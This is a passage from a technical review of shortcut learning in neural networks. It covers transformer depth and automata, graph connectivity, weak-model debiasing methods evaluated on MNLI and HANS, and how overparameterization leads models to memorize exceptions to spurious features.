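Chou and Hoang attribute the two-layer result to what they call shortcut saturation. When $r$ is high, the network learns the shortcut very early. It then gets most training sequences right with high confidence, so the loss on those sequences approaches zero and they produce almost no gradient, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. The network confidently gets the exceptions to the shortcut wrong, so their gradients stay close to 1. In a network with enough capacity, training on these exceptions eventually produces a mechanism for computing the sum.

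Chou and Hoang put the imbalance between the two pulls at a factor of at least $r/(1-r)$. A simple case shows where this number comes from. A network that knows only the shortcut does best by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of $r$. An ordinary example then pulls with strength $1 - r$ and an exception with strength $r$, so

$$\frac{\text{pull of one exception}}{\text{pull of one ordinary example}} = \frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9 \quad \text{at } r = 0.9$$

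At the end of training, Chou and Hoang measured a factor of 8.8 in networks with one layer and one head. In networks with two layers and two heads per layer, the factor averaged 16.8 but varied widely between runs.

This factor compares single examples, and there are nine ordinary examples for every exception. The total pull from the ordinary examples ($0.9 \times 0.1$) therefore cancels the total pull from the exceptions ($0.1 \times 0.9$). Any network that has settled on the shortcut should show the same balance. In the one-layer, one-head networks, the gradients from the two groups did point in almost exactly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.98, where −1 is exactly opposite). At $r = 0.7$ the formula gives a factor of 2.33, and the measured factor was 2.37. A factor of nine is thus not enough to move a network off the shortcut. There must also be a change to the parameters that improves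 the exceptions without making the ordinary examples worse.

A one-layer network has little capacity for such a change. At $r = 0.9$, its single head ended up putting 98.7% of its attention on the largest number. To compute the sum, the head would have to spread its attention over all five numbers, and the opposed gradients suggest that the first steps in that direction raise the loss on ordinary sequences as much as they lower it on the exceptions. Chou and Hoang describe this as two mechanisms competing for the same parameters.

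A second layer can learn the sum while the first keeps the shortcut. In the two-layer runs that succeeded, accuracy on the exceptions fell to nearly zero and later rose to 100%, while accuracy on the ordinary sequences stayed high. The rise began between a few hundred and more than 10,000 passes into training. A second head per layer seemed to speed this up. At $r = 0.9$, the first head that helped with both kinds of sequence appeared after about 960 passes on average, compared with about 3,200 with one head per layer.

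These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it. For example, Chou and Hoang did not force attention away from the largest number to see whether the network would then learn the sum.

### Was one layer too few?

The one-layer, one-head networks in the table were large enough to compute the rule, since ten of the 30 learned it perfectly at $r = 0.5$. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) also show, in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, how a single transformer layer can compute parity, with attention counting the odd inputs and the fully connected part working out whether the count is odd. In an easier version of Chou and Hoang's task, with numbers from 0 to 10, eight of ten one-layer, one-head networks succeeded at $r = 0.7$ but only one of ten at $r = 0.9$. These networks had enough capacity to compute the sum, but the stronger shortcut at $r = 0.9$ kept most of them from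 learning it.

Some of the failures may also be due to limited training time. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports that single-layer transformers needed substantially more passes through the data to generalize than two-layer ones did. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a three-block transformer on 80,000 examples to compute the parity of nine bits hidden among 18. Its accuracy was 50.1% after 10,000 training steps, no better than guessing, but 100% after up to 100,000 steps. A researcher who had stopped at 10,000 steps might have concluded that the network was too small.

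Deeper networks do not do better on every task either. When Chou and Hoang replaced parity with the remainder after division by three and used the largest number's remainder as the shortcut, the one-layer, one-head networks did best. They succeeded in 50% of runs at $r = 0.5$, while no two-layer version exceeded 27% at any ratio. (With three possible answers, a shortcut that is right half the time does carry information.) Chou and Hoang have no explanation for the reversal.

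The success rates also count networks that computed the sum only briefly. With stronger weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the parameters during training), 21 of the 30 largest networks reached a perfect score at $r = 0.9$, but 15 of those 21 then fell back to nearly the same performance as the shortcut.

It is also unclear whether a strong shortcut would help in other tasks. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer fully connected networks to compute the parity of one set of bits, with the parity of a smaller set as the shortcut. The networks learned the intended rule more slowly when the two parities were strongly correlated, though with an unlimited supply of new examples they eventually learned it even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time.

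This may be because the two studies used different kinds of shortcut. Qiu and colleagues built theirs from bits that the intended rule did not use. In Chou and Hoang's task, the largest number is one of the five being summed, so a network that has learned to read its parity has already learned part of the intended rule. Their other shortcut, the parity of the first number, also uses one of the five, and it gave similar results in two-layer networks. Shortcut saturation may therefore help only when the shortcut is a step toward the intended rule. The studies also differ in network design and data supply, so this remains a guess.

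### How much depth a rule needs

Parity is easy for a transformer because the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues worked out the depth needed for a much larger class of rules, those an automaton can carry out. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving from one state to the next with each input. A light switch with the inputs "flip" and "leave" is a simple example, and tracking its state is the parity task.

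A network could simulate an automaton by carrying out one step per layer, but 100 inputs would then take 100 layers. Liu and colleagues use the word "shortcut" for any solution that uses far fewer layers than steps. Such a solution gives the right state for every sequence of the length it was built for and does not depend on accidental regularities in the data, so calling it a "shallow solution" avoids confusion with the other meaning of "shortcut" in this report.

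Shallow solutions exist because a network can combine inputs in parallel. It can work out the joint effect of each pair of neighboring inputs, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, which covers 100 inputs in seven rounds. Some automata have structure that allows even fewer layers:

| Automaton | Depth that suffices for $T$ inputs |
|---|---|
| Parity | 1 layer |
| Position on a line with a wall at each end | 2 layers |
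| Any automaton built from counters and resettable memory | Fixed, whatever the value of $T$ |
| Any automaton | Proportional to $\log T$ |

The smallest automaton outside the third group has 60 states. It tracks the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, each equivalent to an even number of swaps. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth and practical width can simulate this automaton on arbitrarily long sequences, so a network can be too shallow to compute the intended rule.

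Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, measured how depth limits trained transformers on this task. They recorded the longest sequence $n$ that the best network of each size could follow with at least 95% accuracy. For networks of depth $d$ between 6 and 24 layers, the results fit

$$d = 4.8\,\log_2 n - 15.8$$

By this formula, six layers can follow about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Adding width helped much less. At six layers, making the network eight times wider raised the limit from about 9 rearrangements to about 30. One network can therefore be able to compute the intended rule while another with a similar parameter count is not, depending on how they divide their parameters between depth and width.

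Ordinary training often finds shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with one to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton with a finite number of states, the best run exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. More complicated automata needed deeper networks.

But the learned solutions were fragile. In the parity task, half the training inputs were ones on average, so the networks had rarely seen sequences with very many or very few of them. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones, accuracy dropped, as one would expect if the networks counted the ones and had learned which counts were odd only for the counts common in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates its state one input at a time, remained perfectly accurate in both tests.

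A shallow solution that a network has only partly learned can fail much as an ordinary shortcut does, but the cause is a gap in the training data rather than a lack of layers. Liu and colleagues largely avoided the problem by training transformers to write out intermediate states and attend mainly to recent ones, so that the models worked step by step like a recurrent network.

Networks that can't track the full state may still learn a simpler summary of it. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained four-layer transformers on a task with 12 states that fall into three classes of four. Beyond the first few inputs, the network predicted the right class 99.96% of the time but the right state only 24.98% of the time, about the 25% expected from guessing within the class. Much longer training hardly helped. After five million updates on a related task with 24 states,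 a network could track the exact state for only nine inputs. These summaries are accurate but incomplete, so they would not mislead a network on unusual data the way a background cue does.

Size also matters less once a network can do the whole task. Li, Guo and Andreas (*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, 2025) trained language models to follow rearrangements of three or five objects. Some models combined the rearrangements in parallel, while others first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even and used that to narrow down the answer. The second group generally did worse on long sequences. Which method a model learned depended mainly on its design and starting parameters, and size had little effect.

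### Training on problems that are out of reach

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows a clearer link between missing depth and a harmful shortcut. In its task, transformers receive a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them, and predict which pairs of points are connected by a path. The intended method follows links outward from each point. The shortcut counts each point's links and predicts that a path connects any two points with many links. This usually works on random graphs but fails when a graph has two separate clusters, each with many internal links.

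Each layer can join up to three path segments found by the previous layer, so $L$ layers can follow paths of up to $3^L$ links. Ye and colleagues proved this limit for a simplified transformer with no negative weights. In experiments, two-layer networks were reliable up to distances of 9 and three-layer networks up to 27, as predicted. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit as the simplified one.

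Their analysis of training shows how the limit can push a network toward the shortcut. If a path is short enough to follow, the intended method gets the answer right, and the shortcut increases the loss by predicting links between unconnected points. If the path between two points is too long, the intended method misses the connection, and only the shortcut can reduce the loss. Enough of these pairs in the training data will strengthen the shortcut, and the network will then use it on easy graphs too.

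Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 points. It was almost perfect on new random graphs but got almost none right when each graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points. The network was capable of computing the intended method on these chains, since no path in them is longer than nine links. When they removed training graphs with paths longer than the network could handle, the same kind of network succeeded on the chains. Leaving in a small share of those graphs did no harm.

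This supports a modified form of the hypothesis. The network had enough layers to solve the test problems, but it learned the shortcut because some of its training problems were too hard for it. Making the training set easier prevented this without increasing the network's capacity.

Adding layers did not fix the failure, though it should have, since deeper networks can solve harder problems. Ye and colleagues trained deeper networks on the unrestricted graphs and searched extensively over training settings, but every network failed the same tests. Three layers can follow paths of 27 links, and connecting two points in a 20-point graph never takes more than 19, so no training problem was beyond the deeper networks' limit. Something other than a lack of depth must have kept them from learning the intended method.

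Experiments with one-layer networks, whose limit is three links, suggest that the training problems can also be too easy. Networks trained only on graphs with distances of up to two links could not handle chains with distances of three, and those trained on distances of up to four struggled even with the shorter chains. Networks trained on distances up to their limit of three did best overall.

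## Small networks used to find shortcuts in data

A network that can't do a task may still learn its shortcuts. The language model with no access to word order, for example, could rely only on word overlap. Some methods for reducing shortcut use therefore train a weak network first, treat the examples it gets right as likely to contain a shortcut, and train a larger network mainly on the others. This should help only if the weak network succeeds largely by using shortcuts, so the results of these methods test that assumption.

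### Down-weighting what a small network masters

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, argue that a very simple solution to a hard problem will probably fail outside the training data. They begin by training a low-capacity network on the whole training set in the ordinary way. Each training image $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$ then gets a weight equal to the probability that the small network assigns to wrong answers:

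$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

An image's weight is 0.02 if the small network gives the correct label a probability of 98%, and 0.5 if it gives that label 50%. Dagaev and colleagues then train a large network, multiplying each image's loss by its weight after rescaling the weights in each batch to add up to one. Within a batch, the loss on the first image counts a twenty-fifth as much as the loss on the second.

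They tested the method on CIFAR-10, with a separate task for each of the 45 pairs of classes. They planted a shortcut in 30% of the training images. One version was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. Another was a faint noise pattern over the whole image, different for each class. The small network had a single convolutional layer with four filters, followed by a classification layer. The large network was a 56-layer ResNet or an 11-layer network of another standard design.

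The small network's weights predicted well which images contained the shortcut. A classifier given only an image's weight could tell whether the shortcut was present with 91.5% accuracy for the colored line and 90.4% for the noise. With weights from a large network, accuracy was 70.0%, the same as always answering "no shortcut". The large network had probably learned to classify nearly all the images correctly, with or without the line.

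After ordinary training, the large networks did very well on test images with the usual shortcut and poorly when the two classes' shortcuts were swapped. When a small network was used to weight the training images, the large networks did about equally well on both kinds of test image and on images with no shortcut. Using a large network to set the weights helped less on the swapped images and lowered accuracy on the other two kinds. The method also helped less with pairs of classes that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that in these cases the small network could learn about the objects themselves, so the method also reduced the weight of useful images.

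### Training on the weak model's mistakes

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues applied the idea to language in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020). Their main training set was MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The weak model was TinyBERT (about 4 million parameters), and the main model was BERT-base (110 million). They trained TinyBERT in the ordinary way and then froze its parameters.

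To train the main model they used a product of experts. For each possible answer $j$, they added the weak model's score $w_j$ to the main model's score $m_j$:

$$e_j = w_j + m_j$$

These scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so adding them is the same as multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. The loss depends on the combined prediction, but training updates only the main model, which is used alone at test time.

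A case with two possible answers shows the effect. Let $w$ and $m$ be the log-odds that the weak and main models give to the correct answer. The gradient with respect to $m$ then has size

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m}\right| = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,w+m}}$$

Suppose the main model is undecided, so that $m = 0$:

| Weak model | $w$ | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 98% sure of the correct answer | 4 | 0.018 |
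| Undecided | 0 | 0.500 |
| 98% sure of the wrong answer | −4 | 0.982 |

When the weak model is undecided, the main model gets the same gradient as in ordinary training. When the weak model is already right, the gradient is 28 times smaller, because the combined prediction has little room to improve. When the weak model is confidently wrong, the main model gets almost twice the usual gradient and has to outweigh the mistake.

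TinyBERT's mistakes mostly followed known shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation such as "not". In another 43%, it predicted that the first sentence implied the second, and the two shared many words.

### Results on HANS

Sanh and colleagues tested for word-overlap shortcuts with HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues built to defeat them. HANS covers the general word-overlap cue and two narrower versions of it. One is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The other applies only to complete grammatical units, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". Each of the three cues has ten sentence templates,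 with 1,000 pairs per template. The cue gives the right answer for five of the templates and the wrong answer for the other five.

Training on MNLI does little to discourage a model from relying on these cues. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the most general cue and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks, so a model could classify those pairs correctly with another shortcut.

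HANS has only two answers, "implies" and "does not imply", so guessing gives 50%. Sanh and colleagues averaged their results over six training runs:

| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, cue right | HANS, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT-base, ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT-base, both losses combined | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

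Product-of-experts training roughly doubled BERT-base's accuracy on the half of HANS where the cue is wrong. But accuracy fell by 17 points on the half where the cue is right, so part of the change came from the model answering "does not imply" more often. Averaged over both halves, accuracy rose only from 62.4% to 68.8%. Adding back the ordinary loss restored most of the lost MNLI accuracy, but it also restored about half of the original reliance on the cue.

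### How weak the weak model has to be

Sanh and colleagues then repeated the training with larger weak models, up to 41.4 million parameters. With the largest, the main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs where the cue is wrong but 3% on the pairs where it is right, an average of 50%, so it was almost always answering "does not imply". It scored 28% on MNLI, where guessing among three answers gives about 33%. A stronger weak model gets most of the training set right, using valid patterns as well as shortcuts, and the main model then learns mostly from the remaining examples, which are unrepresentative.

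Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, ran into the same problem. They chose small models that did well on their own with at most half the parameters of the large ones. When they trained a small model alone, froze it and then trained the large one alongside it, performance was always poor and sometimes close to guessing. They concluded that the small model had probably learned far more than the shortcuts, which pushed the large model away from valid ways to do the task.

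Their solution was to train both models together, an arrangement they call a mixed-capacity ensemble. The loss on the combined prediction is joined by a smaller penalty on the small model's own errors:

$$\text{loss} = L(\text{combined prediction}) + 0.2\,L(\text{small model's prediction})$$

Either model could learn a simple cue, but the extra term makes the total loss lower when the small model learns it. The large model can then learn patterns that the small one can't represent. To keep the two from learning the same thing, Clark and colleagues repeatedly refit each model's final layer so that the model predicts the label as well as possible by itself. If both models use the same evidence, the combined prediction counts it twice and the loss goes up, so training tends to remove it from one of them.

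The method improved accuracy on every test set designed to penalize a shortcut:

| Task | Shortcut test, ordinary | Shortcut test, ensemble | Usual test, ordinary | Usual test, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with colored backgrounds | 67.8% | 81.2% | 95.5% | 93.9% |
| Questions about images | 57.7% | 66.1% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Sentence pairs (HANS and MNLI) | 61.0% | 64.4% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
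| Animals with misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 80.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

The gain on animals was small compared with the 87.7% that Clark and colleagues reached using a model hand-built to capture the background cue. The difference in capacity also mattered, since the result was often worse than with no debiasing when they used the same model in both roles.

A detector can also be weak because it has seen little data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used a full-size BERT-base as the weak model but trained it on only 2,000 MNLI examples. The main model scored 55.2% on the HANS pairs where the cue is wrong and 80.7% on MNLI, almost the same as with TinyBERT. This fits the description-length account, in which a shortage of data favors the simpler rule even in a network that could represent a better one. Small size is only one way to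 make a shortcut detector, so the success of small detectors is not evidence that parameter count is the main cause of shortcut learning.

### Easy examples that contain no shortcut

These methods treat an example as suspect when a weak model gets it right, but some of these examples are just easy, and others contain a shortcut that the main model doesn't use. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021, *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*) measured how often TinyBERT and BERT-base rely on different evidence when both are right. They deleted the words of each example one at a time, recorded how much each deletion changed the score for the correct answer, and compared the two models' patterns. Two people checked 1,000 cases by hand across four experimental settings, and their judgments agreed closely with this measure.

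The weak model and BERT-base used clearly different evidence on 32% of the 6,090 MNLI examples that both got right. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the figure was close to half. In one MNLI example, the weak model predicted a contradiction mainly from the word "never", while BERT-base also used "worked" in the first sentence and "never worked" in the second. Down-weighting such an example wastes good training data. Amirkhani and Pilehvar add that BERT-base might still be using a different shortcut in these cases.

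The waste lowers ordinary accuracy. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, Utama and colleagues' product-of-experts training lowered the F1 score for duplicates (which combines how many the model finds with how often it is right when it flags one) from 87.9 to 77.4. They then gradually flattened the weak model's probabilities during training, so that all examples count more equally towards the end, and the score rose to 80.7. On MNLI the same change raised accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered the HANS average from 68.5% to 66.8%.

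The problem may be worse on real-world data. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how many examples contain a feature strongly linked to the label. Every example did in the standard benchmarks it examined, compared with 8% in COCO, a collection of web photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and 15% in a dataset of criminal risk assessments. The paper found that existing methods based on a biased helper model could not handle data in which so few examples contain a shortcut. In such data, most of the helper's correct predictions have to come from something other than the shortcut.

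*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, April 2026) reports almost no loss of accuracy, but it does not test small networks. It used SNLI, another sentence-pair dataset. The helper model had 14 million parameters, the same as the main model, and was weak because it received only the second sentence of each pair. The training procedure also differs from that of Sanh and colleagues. Instead of combining the two models' predictions, it gives each example less weight the more confident the helper is, even if the helper is wrong.

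Accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of test pairs on which the main model agreed with the helper fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The meaning of that drop depends on the helper's own accuracy, which Mathew gives as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. Only the lower figure is compatible with the reported agreement, because a helper with 57.7% accuracy would have to agree with a model with 89.1% accuracy on at least 46.8% of pairs. If the helper's accuracy is 45.8%, a perfect model would agree with it on 45.8% of pairs, so the drop is about as large as one could hope for. On 150 pairs with negation and high word overlap, the gain was about six pairs. Mathew's comparison of different weighting strengths is a simulation, so it is not evidence about how to set them.

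### Large networks learn the same cues

The successful detectors had learned the shortcut and not much else. This supports the idea that a small network often learns a shortcut when it cannot learn the intended rule. It is not evidence that large networks avoid shortcuts under ordinary training, since the large networks in these experiments did so only after the researchers changed their training. On the HANS pairs where the cue is wrong, BERT-base scored 26.7%, which is better than TinyBERT's 0.4% but far below what guessing would achieve. Amirkhani and Pilehvar also found that the two models relied on similar words in about two-thirds of the MNLI examples that both got right.

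Utama and colleagues observed the preference for shortcuts directly by adding a number to the second sentence in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. The number usually indicated the correct label. Early in ordinary training, BERT-base reached 100% accuracy on test pairs whose number indicated the correct label and almost zero on pairs whose number indicated a wrong one.

Debiasing does not remove the cue from the large network either. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained simple classifiers to tell from BERT's internal activity whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. They measured how easy this was by how much the activity helped compress a list of the answers, with a higher compression ratio meaning the cue was easier to detect. The ratio was 3.2 after ordinary training on MNLI and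 between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing with TinyBERT. The debiased models did better on HANS, which suggests they had changed how they used the cue, even though they represented it more clearly.

A shortcut sometimes hurts the larger network more. Dagaev and colleagues trained a one-layer linear classifier and a 56-layer ResNet on handwritten digits whose color gave away the label. On colored test digits, the linear classifier scored 97.0% and the ResNet 99.9%. They suggest treating such a small gap as a warning that the data contains a shortcut. On ordinary digits, the linear classifier scored 61.7% and the ResNet 38.4%, though results varied a good deal between runs. The ResNet scored 99.6% when trained on ordinary digits, so its low score wasn't due to an inability to classify them.

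Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found a similar pattern in a widely used collection of real and fake news. All the real articles came from one news agency, so a model could recognize its house style instead of judging whether a story was true. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, did better than a linear word-counting model on articles like those in training. On unfamiliar topics, its average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones) fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the linear model. The two models differ in design and pretraining as well as size, so the result can't be attributed to capacity alone. On a separate collection of political claims, both performed close to chance.

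## Spare capacity and the memorizing of exceptions

In Dagaev and colleagues' test on ordinary digits, the 56-layer network did worse than the linear classifier, but the two differ in more than size. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues varied a model's size while keeping its design the same. Their larger models did better on average but much worse on the groups where the shortcut fails. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that small models are more prone to shortcuts.

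### Giving the exceptions more weight

One of their tasks was to tell blond hair from other hair colors in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Gender is the spurious feature, because most of the blond people in the collection are women. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, so ordinary training would give them less than 1% of the total weight. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimized a reweighted loss, in which an example counts for more if its group is small:

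$$\hat{R}_{\text{rw}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of the training data that belongs to example $i$'s group. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and each landbird on land a weight of about 1.4, so that each of the four groups contributes a quarter of the total. A rule based on the background then gets two groups right and two wrong, so its weighted error is 50% instead of 5%, no better than chance.

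Small models did much better than large ones on this objective:

| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, overparameterized | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random projections | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, overparameterized | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The large models failed on the smallest group in each dataset, blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, even though they had fitted every training image in those groups. The best Waterbirds model was small but far from the smallest. CelebA is the better test of network size because all the Waterbirds models used the same pretrained image features.

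A small network can't memorize each of the heavily weighted exceptions. If it followed the background, its loss on them would stay high, so it can lower the total loss only by using the bird. A large network can follow the background on most images and memorize the rest, but memorizing one waterbird on land doesn't help it recognize another. Once it has memorized an exception, the loss on that image is close to zero, and multiplying it by 86 makes little difference.

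This shows how a large network can rely on a shortcut and still fit its training data, but not why it would learn the shortcut in the first place. The network could just as well rely on the bird and memorize the images where the bird is hard to make out.

### Counting the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favors whichever solution requires less memorizing. They tested this on simulated data with two equally simple features, one for the label and one for a spurious attribute. Each of the 3,000 training points is a list of 200 numbers. Half of the numbers equal the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus noise with a variance of 100. The other half equal the spurious attribute, also $+1$ or $-1$, plus noise with a variance of 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the points.

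Consider a rule that averages the 100 spurious numbers and takes the sign. Averaging leaves noise with a variance of 0.01, so the rule identifies the attribute almost perfectly and misses only the points where the attribute disagrees with the label:

$$0.10 \times 3{,}000 = 300$$

A rule that averages the 100 core numbers is left with noise of variance 1, as large as the signal. The average has the wrong sign whenever the noise outweighs the label, which happens with probability $\Phi(-1) \approx 0.159$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This rule therefore misses about

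$$0.159 \times 3{,}000 \approx 476$$

A model that has to reach zero training error must memorize the points its rule misses, and the shortcut leaves it with 176 fewer.

Models trained on simulated data behaved like those trained on photographs. The best small model had a worst-group test error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models leveled off at around 55%. Using the core rule alone would give an error of 15.9% in every group. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious numbers with pure noise, increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error, and a large model had the lowest.

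The harm also depended on how rare the exceptions were. With balanced groups, the shortcut rule would miss 1,500 points, while the core rule would still miss 476. In that case, large models had a lower worst-group error than any of the small ones. By this count, the core rule misses fewer points than the shortcut rule once exceptions exceed about 16% of the data.

The other condition is that the spurious feature must be informative enough compared with the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues measured this by dividing the variance of the core noise by that of the spurious noise. This ratio was 100 in their main simulation, and small models did better than large ones only when it was 1 or more. Counting missed points would instead give a threshold of about 2, but the count is only a rough guide, partly because a real model can combine the two features rather than choose one.

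In Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, the shortcut wins because it is less noisy. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, networks preferred a simple feature even when it was the less reliable one. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that real core features may also be more complex than the shortcut, a difference their simulation leaves out.

### From counts to norms

The formal argument compares norms rather than numbers of missed points. The squared norm of a linear model is the sum of its squared weights. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, many different sets of weights will do so. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss tends toward the direction of the solution with the smallest norm:

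$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

The quantity $y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$ is the margin of example $i$. It is positive if the model classifies the example correctly, and larger the farther the example is on the correct side of the decision boundary. The solution is the same whether or not the loss gives some groups extra weight, so reweighting does not help large models in this theory.

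In the proof, each example has one core number, one spurious number and $N$ numbers of noise. If $N$ is very large, the noise parts of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The model can then memorize an example by adding weight in the direction of that example's noise, which changes its output on that example and hardly at all on any other. If the noise part has squared length $\sigma^2$, raising the example's margin by $m$ adds $m^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared norm of the weights.

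A simplified version of the simulation shows how the costs add up. Set $\sigma^2 = 1$, let the spurious number equal the attribute exactly, and let each rule put a weight of 1 on its own feature. The shortcut rule gives each majority point a margin of exactly 1, so none of them needs memorizing. Each of the 300 exceptions has a margin of $-1$, and raising it by 2 costs 4. With the core rule, the margins vary around 1 with a variance of 1. Half of the points fall short by some amount, and the average cost over all points is 0.5. The squared norms are then

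$$\text{shortcut: } 1 + 4 \times 300 = 1{,}201 \qquad \text{core: } 1 + 0.5 \times 3{,}000 = 1{,}501$$

The norm counts correct answers with a thin margin as well as mistakes. Under the core rule, about 1,500 points need some memorizing, although the rule misclassifies only 476. Both measures still favor the same rule:

| Exceptions | Missed by shortcut | Missed by core rule | Squared norm, shortcut | Squared norm, core rule |
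|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 3,000 | 300 | 476 | 1,201 | 1,501 |
| 1,500 of 3,000 | 1,500 | 476 | 6,001 | 1,501 |

Choosing the best weight for each feature lowers these norms but leaves the same rule cheaper in each row.

Sagawa and colleagues proved the general version as two bounds. Under their noise conditions, with $n$ training examples of which $n_{\min}$ are exceptions, there is a solution using only the shortcut that satisfies

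$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}} \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}$$

while every solution that ignores the shortcut satisfies

$$\lVert w_{\text{core}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

The $\gamma$s are positive constants. The shortcut's norm grows with the number of exceptions, while the norm of a solution that avoids it grows with the size of the whole dataset, so the shortcut has the smaller norm if exceptions are rare enough.

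The full theorem also covers models that use both features. If $N$ is large enough, the worst-group error is at least two-thirds, which is worse than guessing. A reweighted model that has no noise numbers to use for memorizing has a worst-group error below one-quarter, given enough data. The result for large models requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every exception, whereas Waterbirds has about 19. The theorem therefore shows that extra capacity can cause the harm, but it doesn't cover the milder imbalance in the experiments.

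### Discarding most of the data

If large models learn the shortcut because it leaves few exceptions, removing majority examples should make the core feature more attractive. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest. This left 56 images in each of the four Waterbirds groups, or 224 of the original 4,795, and 3.4% of the CelebA training data.

An overparameterized CelebA network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the narrow network trained on the full, reweighted dataset. Their average errors were almost equal (11.1% and 11.3%). With the balanced subsets, larger models had lower worst-group and average error on both the photographs and the simulated data.

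Reweighting and subsampling both give the groups equal influence on the loss, but model size had opposite effects under the two. Reweighting keeps the majority images in the training set, so a model that uses the core feature still has to fit the difficult ones. Subsampling removes most of the majority images, but it has a higher average error than ordinary training, under which the best CelebA network reached 4.6%.

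Penalizing large weights can also limit memorizing. When the penalty was strong enough to keep the large reweighted models from reaching zero training error, their worst-group error was much lower. A small network was still best on CelebA, but on Waterbirds the larger models now seemed to do better.

### Larger models under ordinary training

All these remedies require the researcher to know which group each training image belongs to. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ERM, which doesn't require this. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, started from either pretrained or random parameters, and trained every model until it fitted nearly all the training data.

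Their tasks were Waterbirds, two tasks on CelebA, and the MNLI sentence pairs. In MNLI the spurious feature was a negation word in the second sentence, which usually goes with a contradiction. The hardest group consisted of 1,483 pairs, out of 205,357, in which the first sentence implies the second despite the negation. As model size increased, worst-group error changed as follows:

| Starting parameters | Waterbirds | MNLI | CelebA |
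|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Fell | Fell | Little change |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

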